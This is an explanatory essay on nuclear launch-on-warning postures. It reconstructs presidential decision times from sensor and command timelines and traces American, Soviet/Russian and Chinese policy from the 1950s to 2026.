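# Launch on Warning, Short Decision Times and the Risk from Nuclear False Alarms

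## What is launch on warning, and how are the minutes spent?

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an enemy attack but before the first enemy warhead explodes. It mainly concerns intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) kept in underground silos. These missiles take about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A state that keeps the option needs sensors that can detect a launch on the far side of the world, a leader officers can reach at any hour, and missile crews who can fire within minutes of an order. Advocates want an attacker to know that the silos may be empty when the warheads arrive. Critics fear that a state will launch on a false warning, because nobody can call a ballistic missile back.

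Much of that dispute is about how much time a leader would have to decide. Published estimates range from zero to about twenty minutes. Most of the spread comes from a few easily missed assumptions about how far away the attacker fires, whether the leader waits for a second kind of sensor, and when an order would come too late. The best-known estimates are for an American president because outsiders can reconstruct American procedures in the most detail.

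### When a state can strike back

A state under missile attack can retaliate at three moments. It can launch on warning, while the attacking warheads are still in flight. It can wait for the first nuclear detonation on its soil, which confirms that the attack is real, and then launch what it still has. Or it can ride out the whole attack and retaliate afterwards with the weapons that survive. Waiting lets the state be certain that the attack is real, but it loses whatever missiles the attacker destroys in the meantime.

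That loss would fall unevenly across an arsenal. The United States deploys ICBMs in silos, bombers at air bases, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) on submarines. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study Congress ordered and the Institute for Defense Analyses carried out for the Pentagon, identifies three conditions under which a president would have to choose between using weapons and losing them. Commanders must have warning that the weapons are under threat, have no way to move them to safety, and be able to order and carry out a strike before the incoming warheads land.

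Silo missiles meet all of those conditions. An attacker knows where each silo is, the missile inside cannot move, and the American command system exists partly to make a fast launch possible. A submarine on patrol is very hard to find, and its crew can take countermeasures if they detect a threat. Bombers fall somewhere between, because they are vulnerable on the runway but can take off on warning without starting a war. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant at the Naval Postgraduate School, describes how alert bombers would fly to holding positions and wait there for an order to attack or to go home. A missile cannot wait in the air for orders, and this is the source of use-or-lose pressure, the incentive to fire weapons that may not survive if their owner holds them back.

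The pressure depends on the attack. Chambers and colleagues point out that if a few warheads were heading for a few silos, the United States would still have hundreds of other ICBMs as well as its submarines and bombers, so a president would have little reason to hurry. They expect high pressure only in a massive strike on the nuclear forces that looked likely to succeed, a case they call extremely unlikely. They also identify a source of pressure unrelated to silos. A president who doubted that the communications, or the president, would survive the next few minutes might want to give an order while it was still possible. That worry matters a good deal for submarine attacks.

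### One practice, several names

Official spokesmen have sometimes denied that the United States has a policy of launch on warning while acknowledging one of "launch under attack", but the two differ less than their names suggest. *Terminology*, a note by the Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons published with an essay by the physician Alan Phillips, cites the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's dictionary of military terms, which defined launch under attack as a launch that follows tactical warning of a strategic nuclear attack and comes "prior to first impact". Peace campaigners meant exactly that by launch on warning. The definition does not require any bombs to have gone off, though the word "attack" might suggest that they have.

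Other writers distinguish launch on warning from launch under attack by the quality of the evidence. In Marsh's usage, launch on warning is a launch based on a report from one family of sensors, in which the warning commander has only low confidence. Launch under attack requires two different families to agree that missiles are coming, with predicted impact points on friendly territory, and the commander then reports high confidence. Phillips thought this distinction too uncertain to rely on. If communications with one set of sensors failed at a critical moment, he argued, commanders would come under great pressure to act on the other set alone. In the deterrence literature, "launch on warning" can also include firing before the enemy has launched anything, on strong evidence that it is about to. This is pre-emption, which raises different problems.

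Chambers and colleagues found the existing vocabulary so burdened that they coined their own phrase, "employ before destruction". It is simpler to use "launch on warning" for any launch between the sensors' report and the first explosion, to distinguish its one-sensor and two-sensor versions, and to keep "launch under attack" for the official American option, which officials tie to confirmation by two kinds of sensor. The terms then cover the same period and differ in how much proof a president needs before launching.

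Prompt launch is the ability to fire within minutes of an order, whatever the reason for the order. Chambers and colleagues list two uses for it besides saving threatened missiles: answering an enemy's limited nuclear strike quickly enough to discourage another, and destroying enemy weapons before the enemy can fire them. A government could therefore, in principle, renounce launch on warning and still keep missiles that can be fired within minutes.

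### From a rocket's heat to a radar track

The first warning comes from satellites that detect the infrared light from a rising ICBM's motors, which burn for several minutes. The current American constellation, the Space-Based Infrared System, detects a launch within minutes of liftoff, according to Cortino and Murphy (2026) in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology. Before the United States had such satellites, it depended on large radars in the far north, which could track a missile only once it was well on its way. Those radars gave commanders about fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive. Satellites roughly doubled that time by detecting the launch itself.

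Marsh breaks the first minutes down further. Within about 30 seconds, the satellite system issues a "quick look" report that something resembling a launch has occurred. Over the next minute and a half, it adds a probable launch point and direction of flight. Labelling the event a threat or no threat takes another half-minute. These steps take longer if operators ask a ground station whether its equipment shows the same thing, or if the signal resembles a natural phenomenon.

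The best official evidence on missile warning is an instruction that US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the American nuclear forces, issued in 2011 and released with redactions in 2018. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, summarises the process it describes as three successive tasks. In detection, operators and software pick out an event from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. In discrimination, they analyse its location and heading to judge whether it threatens the United States or its allies. In notification, they pass the result to the command centres. A sensor tuned to miss nothing will sometimes report things that are not there, and according to the instruction, the rate of anomalous reports can be adjusted but will never reach zero.

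STRATCOM balances speed against accuracy differently for different missiles. For short-range missiles in a regional war, where troops may have only moments to take cover, it prefers speed and accepts more false reports. For an attack on North America, it demands warning that is unambiguous as well as timely, although the same satellites feed both warning systems.

Once the motors burn out, a missile gives off far less infrared light, and the second detection has to come from radar. Early-warning radars stand in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain. They cannot detect a missile below their horizon, so confirmation has to wait until the missile rises above it. For an ICBM, Marsh allows three to seven minutes between the satellite system's threat label and the radar detection, which puts the second detection between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch. An attacker can lengthen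 the interval by firing on a low, flattened path, which keeps the missile below the radar horizon for longer.

Dual phenomenology, or two-sensor confirmation, is the rule that two physically different kinds of sensor must agree. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning motor, and radars detect a solid object in flight. A reflection of sunlight that resembles a rocket plume should therefore produce no radar track, and a flock of birds that appears on radar should produce no plume. The rule protects best against natural phenomena and faults inside one sensor. A fault in the computers that combine and display the reports could in principle get around it, so operators also telephone the sensor sites directly and ask what their own screens show.

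Sensors can disagree about the details of an attack even when it is real. Marsh notes that if a satellite places a launch at one point and a radar places it at another, the display may show two launches instead of one, and that four or five missiles surrounded by debris can look like thirty. The size of an attack matters as much as whether it is real, because a president has far less reason to launch if only a few silos are threatened than if the whole force is. The sensors may confirm that an attack is real some time before they show how large it is.

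### The conferences and the order

While the sensors gather data, officers hold a series of telephone conferences, each bringing in more senior people. Marsh describes how this worked in 1985. Duty officers stood watch at four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian organisation in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and its alternate in Maryland. An officer at any of these posts who saw signs of a possible threat could call a missile display conference. In these routine conferences, the participants checked the data with the sensor sites, which Marsh expected to take about two minutes if the data did not conflict.

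If the sites confirmed what the displays showed, NORAD's commander called a threat assessment conference. This added senior officers, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order precautions such as getting the bombers ready to take off. The highest level was the missile attack conference, which included the president. Nobody had ever called one when Marsh wrote. Her thesis is also unclear about how much confidence was needed to call one. In one place she says the president is brought in only with high confidence, which requires two kinds of sensor to agree. In another she says NORAD's commander calls the conference with high or low confidence. Under the second version, a president could learn of an attack, and have to consider answering it, based on a single kind of sensor.

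The conference names have since changed. The STRATCOM instruction refers to National Event and National Threat conferences, which presumably perform many of the same functions as the older ones. Under the instruction, NORAD's commander still validates and assesses any attack on North America.

The fullest public account of the part of the process that involves the president is Bruce Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), a minute-by-minute timeline that starts when Russia fires. Blair was a missile launch officer who later became a leading critic of launch on warning.

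Satellites detect the missile plume in the first minute. By the fourth, the warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must rate their confidence that a nuclear attack is under way as none, medium or high. If the rating is medium or high, officers spend until about the ninth minute contacting the president and connecting whichever advisers they can reach. The head of STRATCOM then has roughly one minute to describe the threat, explain the response options and their consequences (mainly the number of Russian civilians who would die) and recommend one option. The president deliberates from the tenth minute to the seventeenth. About a dozen senior figures may be on the line by then, including the secretaries of defense and state, but they stay silent unless the president asks for their views. In exercises and real events, some have failed to join in time.

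In Blair's sequence, the briefing comes before the radars have reported. They detect the missiles between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, so a president may be weighing the options on satellite evidence alone. If the radar report arrived in the fifteenth minute, the president would have two minutes left to act on it.

Chambers and colleagues dispute the idea, which this sort of timeline encourages, that the process works like a conveyor belt. In their account, leaders would move back and forth between assessing the situation and working out options, and an order to fire is one possible outcome rather than the default. They are right that a president can always decline to launch. But a president who wants to save the silo missiles does not gain any time, because the incoming warheads' arrival sets the deadline.

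According to Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, new presidents learn at their nuclear briefing that they can order a launch without anyone's agreement, that the order can go out within minutes, and that nobody can countermand it afterwards if the alarm turns out to be false. In Blair's timeline, the president tells the Pentagon's war room which option to carry out and proves his or her identity with a set of codes, which takes about thirty seconds. By minute 20, the war room has sent the launch crews a message half the length of a tweet, containing the chosen option, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. The crews check the message against codes they hold, target and unlock the missiles, and send the launch signal by minute 22. The missiles leave their silos in a pre-programmed sequence that lasts five minutes. The last one launches in minute 27, as the first Russian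 warheads begin to land.

### The subtraction

Decision time is what remains to a leader after officers have assessed the warning and before an order would come too late:

decision time = flight time − (detection and assessment) − (order transmission and launch)

The sequence of steps in this formula is well documented. Official or semi-official descriptions cover the sensors, the two-sensor rule, NORAD's role, the existence of the conferences and the checking of the order. The durations are less well documented. Marsh assumed reasonable flight times for the sake of discussion and based her estimates of the human steps on them. Blair does not give the evidence behind each of his intervals. Neither could time a real missile attack conference, because none had taken place. The Pentagon study put its more sensitive operational detail in a classified annex. The minutes below are therefore informed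 reconstructions, and differences of two or three minutes between them are to be expected.

Marsh starts with an ICBM that lands thirty minutes after launch. In her quickest case, the radars confirm the attack at 5.5 minutes and NORAD's commander takes another 30 seconds to state a level of confidence, for a total of six minutes. She then allows three minutes to encode, transmit and check the order and fire. That leaves 30 − 6 − 3 = 21 minutes. In her slowest case, radar confirmation comes four minutes later. She also doubles the time for the launch, because three minutes is enough only if every component works and nobody hesitates, and she thinks people receiving a real order would lose time to shock, confusion and denial. That leaves 30 − 10 − 6 = 14 minutes. When she adds the conferences to the model, each result falls by about half a minute.

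Blair's figures fit the same formula but allow less time. The first warheads land after 27 minutes. The president has heard the briefing by minute 10 and must give the order by minute 17 for all the selected missiles to escape, which leaves seven minutes to decide.

| Attack and estimate | Flight time | Detection and assessment | Order and launch | Left for the president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM, Marsh, quickest case | 30 | 6 | 3 | 21 |
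| ICBM, Marsh, slowest case | 30 | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| ICBM, Blair | 27 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| SLBM, Marsh, quickest case | 12 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| SLBM, Marsh, slowest case | 12 | 10 | 6 | none |

For ICBMs, Marsh and Blair differ most in how much time they subtract for the launch itself. Marsh stops counting when the crews have carried out the launch procedure, while Blair counts until the last missile has left. He allows five minutes for the salvo alone, which is more than Marsh allows for the whole launch in her quickest case. A president who was willing to lose the missiles at the end of the sequence would have a few minutes more than Blair allows. A 1975 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, gives an intermediate figure. It estimated that Minuteman, the American silo missile, would be at high altitude "about seven minutes" after the president's decision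 (quoted in National Security Archive, 2019). In Marsh's timeline, that would leave the president between 13 and 17 minutes.

Other published numbers often measure something else. Andrew Brown, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, starts with a thirty-minute flight and subtracts the launch process, which takes two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles. He presents the resulting 28 and 18 minutes as upper limits that must also cover detection, assessment and briefing. For the president alone he cites a figure of "at most twelve minutes" from a commission of Global Zero, a disarmament group. Phillips's limit of twenty minutes covers the officers' conference and the call to the president as well as the decision, so the gap between twenty minutes and seven does not show that the experts disagree by a factor of three.

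The president has some time to decide in all of these ICBM cases, but may have none if the missile comes from a submarine. In the 1980s Soviet submarines regularly patrolled near the American coasts, and Marsh gives flight times of 4 to 15 minutes for their missiles, depending on tactics and firing position. In her example, a missile fired from about 1,000 miles offshore lands after twelve minutes. Radar confirmation takes at least 5.5 minutes, the commander's assessment half a minute and the launch three minutes. That leaves the president three minutes, or about two and a half once Marsh counts the conferences. If confirmation takes the full 9.5 minutes, it arrives too late to order a launch. If the launch procedure takes a more realistic six minutes, the president has no time to decide even with the fastest confirmation. A missile fired from 500 miles also leaves no time to decide.

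An attack from near the coast leaves the least time to think, so a president could hardly follow the two-sensor rule, which guards against error, and still launch on warning. Marsh thinks a president with peaceful intentions would wait for the second sensor, but she concedes that lack of time might force a decision on a low-confidence report, after conferences of perhaps thirty seconds each.

Marsh expected the submarines to aim at bomber bases and command centres, to paralyse the American response long enough for a full ICBM attack to follow. The silos might then stay intact for many minutes after the first detonations, but at minute twelve the president would be about to lose Washington, the Pentagon's war room and the links to the launch crews, and with them the ability to give an order. Marsh's model assumes that communications last until impact, although she notes that a high-altitude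 nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse disrupts radio and electronics, could come as early as seven minutes after a submarine launch. Chambers and colleagues regard an attack on the national leadership as the most worrying case for decision time. How bad it would be depends on whether someone with lawful authority still had a working line to the silos afterwards.

The formula assumes that a launch triggers a warning, which is true of ballistic missiles because their motors burn so brightly. But Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from quiet Russian submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected, in which case the first evidence of the attack would be an explosion.

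## Why did states adopt launch on warning, and who relies on it now?

American officials moved towards launch on warning mainly because Soviet missiles were beginning to threaten American silos just as new satellites were expected to give enough warning to launch the American missiles before they were hit. Officials argued about the option for twenty years before writing it into the war plan, and some of those closest to the decision still thought it a mistake. The National Security Archive, a nongovernmental group in Washington, has published declassified memoranda and meeting notes from 1958 onwards that record much of this argument. Russia's adoption of launch on warning is harder to document, and China is still building the capability.

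### Missiles that nobody could call back

In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor and member of the president's science advisory committee, briefed President Eisenhower on missile warning. He argued that detecting Soviet missiles during launch would give the United States time to ready its own so that they could be "fired before they are destroyed". He did not endorse MIDAS, the infrared satellite the Air Force wanted to build. The committee doubted that engineers could make it work and preferred to put infrared sensors on high-flying U-2 aircraft.

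The Air Force first wanted fast-launching missiles for pre-emption, and launch on warning came later. American planners ranked Soviet bomber bases, missile sites and command posts as "time urgent" targets, which they hoped to destroy before the Soviet Union could use them. The first unified American war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), which Eisenhower approved in 1960, therefore included an option to strike first on intelligence that an attack was imminent. Solid fuel let crews fire the Minuteman in seconds, while the first liquid-fuelled missiles took up to fifteen minutes (Burr, 2001, *Launch on Warning*).

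In July 1960 the Planning Board of the National Security Council, which prepared policy papers for the president, doubted that the United States could launch missiles on warning, as it could bombers. The Board did not trust the new northern radars or their successors to give high-confidence early warning. Its members called it "essential" to avoid firing missiles, which could not be recalled, on a false warning. They asked instead for a reliable bomb alarm system, a network that would report nuclear explosions, although a president who relied on it would have had to wait for the first warheads to land.

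The position of Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, is harder to determine. That November he assured Senator John Stennis that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess a warning, convene the president and his advisers, send the order, and launch all the alert bombers and some of the Atlas missiles. Burr doubts that this was feasible, since crews could launch an Atlas quickly only if they had already fuelled it. Yet when General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's weapons development, defended MIDAS by arguing that it would make launch on warning possible, McNamara reportedly became furious. He told Schriever that the United States "would never launch on warning" while he was secretary and Kennedy was president, even if that took 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

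That story depends on one witness's later recollection, though McNamara's decisions are consistent with it. In August 1962 he refused to deploy MIDAS, partly because stronger silos made early warning less important to him. If enough missiles could survive an attack, a president could wait until it was over before retaliating. McNamara's letter to Stennis described what the forces could do in fifteen minutes, and he could have believed they had that ability while refusing to make its use policy.

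### Satellites and vulnerable silos

Over the next decade, American officials came to fear that the Soviet Union would put several accurate warheads on each of its large SS-9 missiles and destroy the Minuteman force in its silos. The Air Force's satellite project, renamed the Defense Support Program, became operational in the early 1970s. Analysts at the contractor McDonnell Douglas pointed out that with nearly thirty minutes' warning, the United States could launch its missiles before the Soviet warheads arrived, so the warheads would hit empty silos however accurate they were.

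Planners at Strategic Air Command had reached a similar conclusion in 1968. They worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads in the air over the Minuteman fields to stop the missiles from taking off. They decided that firing on warning was "the best military answer" but "politically unacceptable". They expected the political objections to fade as sensors improved and it became faster to reach the president.

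Leading opponents of missile defence, including Senator Albert Gore Sr., brought launch on warning into public debate by suggesting it as another way to protect the silos. The Nixon White House wanted to dismiss the idea as "dangerous and irresponsible", and Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, supplied evidence for doing so. He found that half of the initial reports from one kind of long-range radar were false. But he also expected the new warning satellite to produce perhaps one false alarm a year, which helps to explain why others thought the idea workable.

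In 1970 Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation negotiating arms limits with Moscow, saw three possible responses to the vulnerability of American missile silos. The United States could build a force able to disarm the Soviet Union, adopt launch on warning, or abandon land-based missiles and move entirely to sea. He thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" during an intense crisis, but conceded that vulnerable silos might force Washington into it. Harold Brown, a fellow delegate who later became defense secretary, wanted the capability but not necessarily a doctrine that committed a president to use it. He argued that if the United States could launch on unambiguous warning, Soviet leaders would see an attack on the silos as "relatively risky and unattractive". K. Wayne Smith of the National Security Council staff replied that in a crisis the capability could encourage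 either side to act too soon.

While these officials argued, missile crews were already practising launch on warning. Blair recalled rehearsing it about a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974. The arrangements for informing the president lagged behind. In 1970, a panel reviewing the Pentagon concluded that perhaps no president could be sure an attack was in progress until nuclear weapons had detonated.

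By the mid-1970s, senior officials were content to leave Moscow unsure whether the United States had a policy of launch on warning. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Fred Iklé, the head of the arms control agency, called launch on warning "accident prone", but Henry Kissinger and the Pentagon's leaders cared more about keeping Soviet planners uncertain. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, thought it "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational". The Air Force wanted to go further and prove it could launch on warning by firing a test Minuteman from California in response to a satellite's warning, but the deputy defense secretary cancelled the demonstration. Analysts at RAND similarly recommended in 1975 that the United States build the capability for its deterrent value, keep quiet about it, and never let retaliation depend on using it.

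### Into the war plan

In 1978 Pentagon analysts studying the future of the ICBM force for the Carter administration found that the United States apparently already had a working launch-under-attack capability. They thought it might strengthen deterrence by making Soviet leaders uncertain, but rejected it as a substitute for missiles that could survive an attack. They reasoned that the government could trust it only if the president and possible successors knew the warning systems thoroughly, and if authority could pass quickly to a well-briefed successor when communications with the president failed. The analysts wrote that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

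A separate review of nuclear targeting listed similar dangers, including accidental war, but still recommended the option. Officials described the option as "an interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence" while the Pentagon looked for better ways to protect the silos. They wanted an attack by ICBMs alone on a broad set of military and command targets, while killing as few civilians as that aim allowed. Brown, by then defense secretary, told his staff to start carrying out some of the review's recommendations. The review projected a launch-under-attack option for 1981 or 1982, but planners already included a Minuteman-only version in the war plan that took effect on 1 October 1979.

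Lieutenant Colonel William Odom, who worked on the White House national security staff, asked his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to have the option withdrawn. He argued that the sensors were "just not good enough" to establish that an attack on the silos had begun. He also objected that planners had aimed the missiles at some conventional military sites and at Soviet silos that would already be empty, so the strike would do little to disarm the Soviet Union while risking a major response. Finally, he warned that if the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first wave could destroy many of the warheads in the second, an effect planners call fratricide.

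Better sensors would have answered only the first of these objections. Even after a correct warning, a president would have been launching at empty silos and spoiling the next attack. According to the Archive, Brzezinski probably never passed the memo on. A few weeks later, in November 1979, a false alarm at NORAD gave some support to both sides of the argument over sensors, because the warning was wrong but other warning systems showed that no attack was under way.

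The command system could not yet carry out the option reliably either. In mid-1981 Pentagon analysts examined several launch-under-attack scenarios and rated the prospects poor, whether the attack was a surprise or American forces were already on high alert. In one scenario, attacks on command posts and communications came only 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time. This official result is close to the worst of Marsh's later estimates, in which a submarine attack leaves the president no time at all.

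Under President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13, the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but it would leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how it might respond to a warning. The directive allowed bombers to take off on warning, since they could return. Reagan thus made the uncertainty Kissinger had wanted into written policy and supported it with more spending on command and communications. Meanwhile, the option grew beyond Brown's original idea of a selective strike. Strategic Air Command persuaded him that ICBMs alone could not achieve the plan's objectives, and during the 1980s planners added bombers and submarine missiles, which made it one of the plan's major attack options.

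The government still classifies when planners believed they could launch on warning, and Blair thought the capability had developed gradually. But the order of events is fairly clear. The sensors and the crews' training came first, followed by the formal option, which presidents then described as something they could use without depending on it.

### What American presidents have declared since

That formula has lasted. George W. Bush campaigned in 2000 on removing as many weapons as possible from "high-alert, hair-trigger status", which he considered a relic of the Cold War, but he left the posture unchanged in office. According to Burr, defense legislation had barred the executive branch from de-alerting the missile force since 1996. In his 2013 employment guidance, Barack Obama told the Pentagon to reduce the role of launch under attack in its planning but keep the capability, and he left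 the missiles on alert. The Archive suggests that both presidents may have wanted to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon.

The posture reviews that followed differ more in emphasis than in substance. In 2018 the first Trump administration kept part of the force on daily alert and retained the option of launching it promptly, arguing that this maximised the president's decision time and preserved a range of responses. In 2022 the Biden administration said that the United States kept the ability to launch under attack but did not rely on it for a credible response. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes the administration's explanation that a modern mix of ICBMs, submarines and bombers could "withstand and respond to any strategic attack". The 2022 review informed the updated employment guidance of 2024. Its statement that the United States does not rely on launch under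 attack is close to Reagan's wording, and is consistent with keeping crews able to fire within minutes of an order.

Whether the United States relies on launch on warning depends on what "relies" means. Its submarines could retaliate if every silo were lost, so American deterrence does not need an early launch. But the country still keeps missiles in silos, where an attack could destroy them if they were not launched early. The Air Force cut its deployed Minuteman missiles to 400 under the New START treaty with Russia but kept all 450 silos, according to the Congressional Research Service. In testimony to Congress that April, Kadlec (2026), the assistant defense secretary responsible for nuclear deterrence, called the ICBMs "the most responsive leg" of the force and "highly survivable". If he is right about survivability, a president has less reason to launch quickly.

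The second Trump administration at first planned no new Nuclear Posture Review. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, told senators on 3 March 2026 that the 2018 review was sufficient, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026) reports. Two weeks later, Kadlec told a House subcommittee that the Pentagon was conducting a narrower "nuclear strategy review" instead, according to Liang's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (2026). Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, previewed its results on 5 August at a conference in Omaha.

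Colby and Correll concentrated on regional war. Colby wanted limited nuclear options that a president might find rational to use, and he feared escalation from a local conflict more than a mass attack on the United States. Correll spoke of giving the president more options and "decision space for any conceivable escalation scenario", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). Both confirmed that declaratory policy, the government's public account of when it might use nuclear weapons, would not change. Colby added that the Pentagon would not publish the review, so the review may change the employment guidance without any public statement on launch under attack, which neither man addressed in his reported remarks.

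The review could still affect other states' decisions to launch on warning. NBC News reported that it would put less weight on "damage limitation", the requirement that American forces be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can fire them. In Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Daryl Kimball and Xiaodon Liang argue that this requirement gives Russia and China a reason to launch sooner in a crisis, before American weapons arrive. On that reasoning, giving it less weight would reduce the pressure on them to launch early, but the effect would depend on whether they believed in the change and saw it in American forces. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that the United States was not abandoning its damage-limitation capabilities and was postponing the problem of targeting both countries at once.

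No public version of the review had appeared by late November. On 24 November, Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley asked the Pentagon for a classified briefing on it and for answers to their questions by 15 December, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans*.

### Moscow's warning systems and its doctrine

No comparable collection of documents exists for the Soviet Union. The available evidence suggests that by the late 1960s and early 1970s Soviet planners had considered the same three choices as the Americans: pre-emption, launch on warning and riding out an attack. They doubted that a first strike could destroy the dispersed American forces. They also had doubts about launch on warning, because their early-warning systems were not good enough to justify a quick launch. Retaliating after an attack at least gave the leadership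 time to decide.

Soviet representatives nevertheless talked as if both sides would launch early. In 1969 Georgy Arbatov, who headed a Soviet institute for the study of the United States, told an American official that each side would simply empty its silos as soon as it received warning of an attack. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet arms negotiator, raised a similar possibility in April 1970. When the American negotiator Gerard Smith asked whether governments should fire on the "possibly fallible reading of signals", General Nikolai Ogarkov irritably told an American general that, as a military man, he should know the answer. Ogarkov evidently believed that American military manuals assumed launch on warning, so each side had reason to suspect that the other would not wait.

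The Soviet Union had missiles ready for quick launch before outsiders could establish how its leadership meant to use them. In the late 1970s, Brzezinski reported to Carter that as much as 70 percent of Soviet ICBMs could be ready to launch in about three minutes from their normal state. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, gives a similar time for missiles that had already withstood a nuclear strike, consisting of a 90-second pause and a 60-second launch cycle. The Archive adds that the Soviet Union may not have fielded the necessary missiles, which had continuously spinning gyroscopes, until the early 1980s. Missiles that can fire after a nearby nuclear explosion give their owner an alternative to launching on warning, because some may survive to fire during the attack.

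Experts disagree about what the Soviet Union intended. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to the Soviet posture, and then to Russia's, once Soviet warning systems improved. Podvig contends that the Soviet Union did not have a launch-on-warning posture. A three-minute launch time fits both views, because it would be useful whether leaders waited for detonations or acted on sensor warnings. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a system for passing on a launch order if an attack had destroyed the leadership, so leaders had less need to act while they could still communicate.

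The evidence about present-day Russia is stronger. In October 2018, at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual forum where he takes questions from experts, President Vladimir Putin said Russia would retaliate once its warning system had established that missiles were heading for its territory. The Archive concludes that his statements "strongly suggest" a posture of counterstrike on warning. His remarks on how certain Russia would have to be were unscripted, and he did not say which sensors must agree.

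The nuclear doctrine that Putin approved in November 2024 permits the same course in more formal language. It allows Russia to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable information that an enemy has launched ballistic missiles at Russia or its allies, even if none has landed. Another condition is reliable information about a massed launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that cross the Russian border. These can carry conventional warheads, so sensors that correctly detected the attack might not establish whether it was nuclear. The doctrine does not define "reliable", and it permits a nuclear response without requiring one, so the president can wait.

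### China's early-warning counterstrike

China has long kept a small nuclear force and pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. The US Defense Department believes China is now preparing to launch land-based missiles on warning, a posture the department calls "early-warning counterstrike". Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, considers China's sensors and chain of command a better guide to this shift than its growing number of warheads. Most of what outsiders know about the sensors and chain of command comes from American intelligence assessments.

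The most detailed figures on China's early-warning system are in the Pentagon's December 2025 annual report to Congress. Erickson (2025) summarises its technical findings in *The Pentagon’s New China Report*. According to the Pentagon, China's early-warning satellites can detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground-based radars can probably follow the incoming missiles at high altitude from thousands of kilometres away. If these figures are right, China's first warning is about as fast as the American one in Marsh's timeline. They do not include the time Chinese officers and leaders would need to assess the alert, decide and send an order, and the Pentagon's published findings give no estimate of it.

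The Pentagon also assesses that China has "likely" loaded more than 100 silos, spread over three fields, with solid-fuel DF-31-class ICBMs. It considers these missiles "very likely intended to support" early-warning counterstrike, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US ‘increasingly vulnerable’* (2025). In December 2024 the Chinese military fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre into western China, which the Pentagon took as a sign that China could rapidly launch missiles from many silos. It is unclear from the exercise alone whether crews were responding to a simulated warning or practising a salvo that they might also fire after an attack.

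Independent estimates raise a question about how ready those missiles are. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates China's whole stockpile at about 600 warheads, in line with the Pentagon's figure. But the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that only about 34 are deployed and the rest are in storage, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026). Either most of the loaded silos hold missiles without warheads, or SIPRI's figure is much too low. This matters for launch on warning because a missile whose warhead is in storage cannot be ready to launch within minutes.

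Corruption may also reduce readiness. China has removed several senior commanders of its Rocket Force, which operates its land-based missiles, after corruption investigations. The Pentagon thinks the investigations may have led Chinese leaders to question the force's readiness.

China's publications broadly support the American assessment but contain little of its detail. In its 2015 white paper on military strategy, the Chinese government gave priority to improving strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response, to make its nuclear force more survivable and to deter nuclear threats. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University, treats rapid response and land-based missiles on high alert as prerequisites for the force's further development. Richter and Tom (2026) note in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards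 for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that the textbook hardly mentions false alarms. Neither publication amounts to a public declaration that China will launch before a warhead lands.

Chinese leaders seem to have much the same motive that American officials had in the 1970s. Some Chinese military researchers doubt that the country's arsenal would survive an American strike, and they worry that artificial intelligence could help the United States find and hit its missiles, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026), which reports on a New York Times survey of more than 100 Chinese studies. The survey does not show that the United States can already do this. China has about 320 fixed silos, so it faces the same use-or-lose problem that pushed Washington towards launch on warning.

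China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and launching on a false alarm would break that promise. Launching during a real attack could count as retaliation, even if the Chinese missiles left before any enemy warhead exploded.

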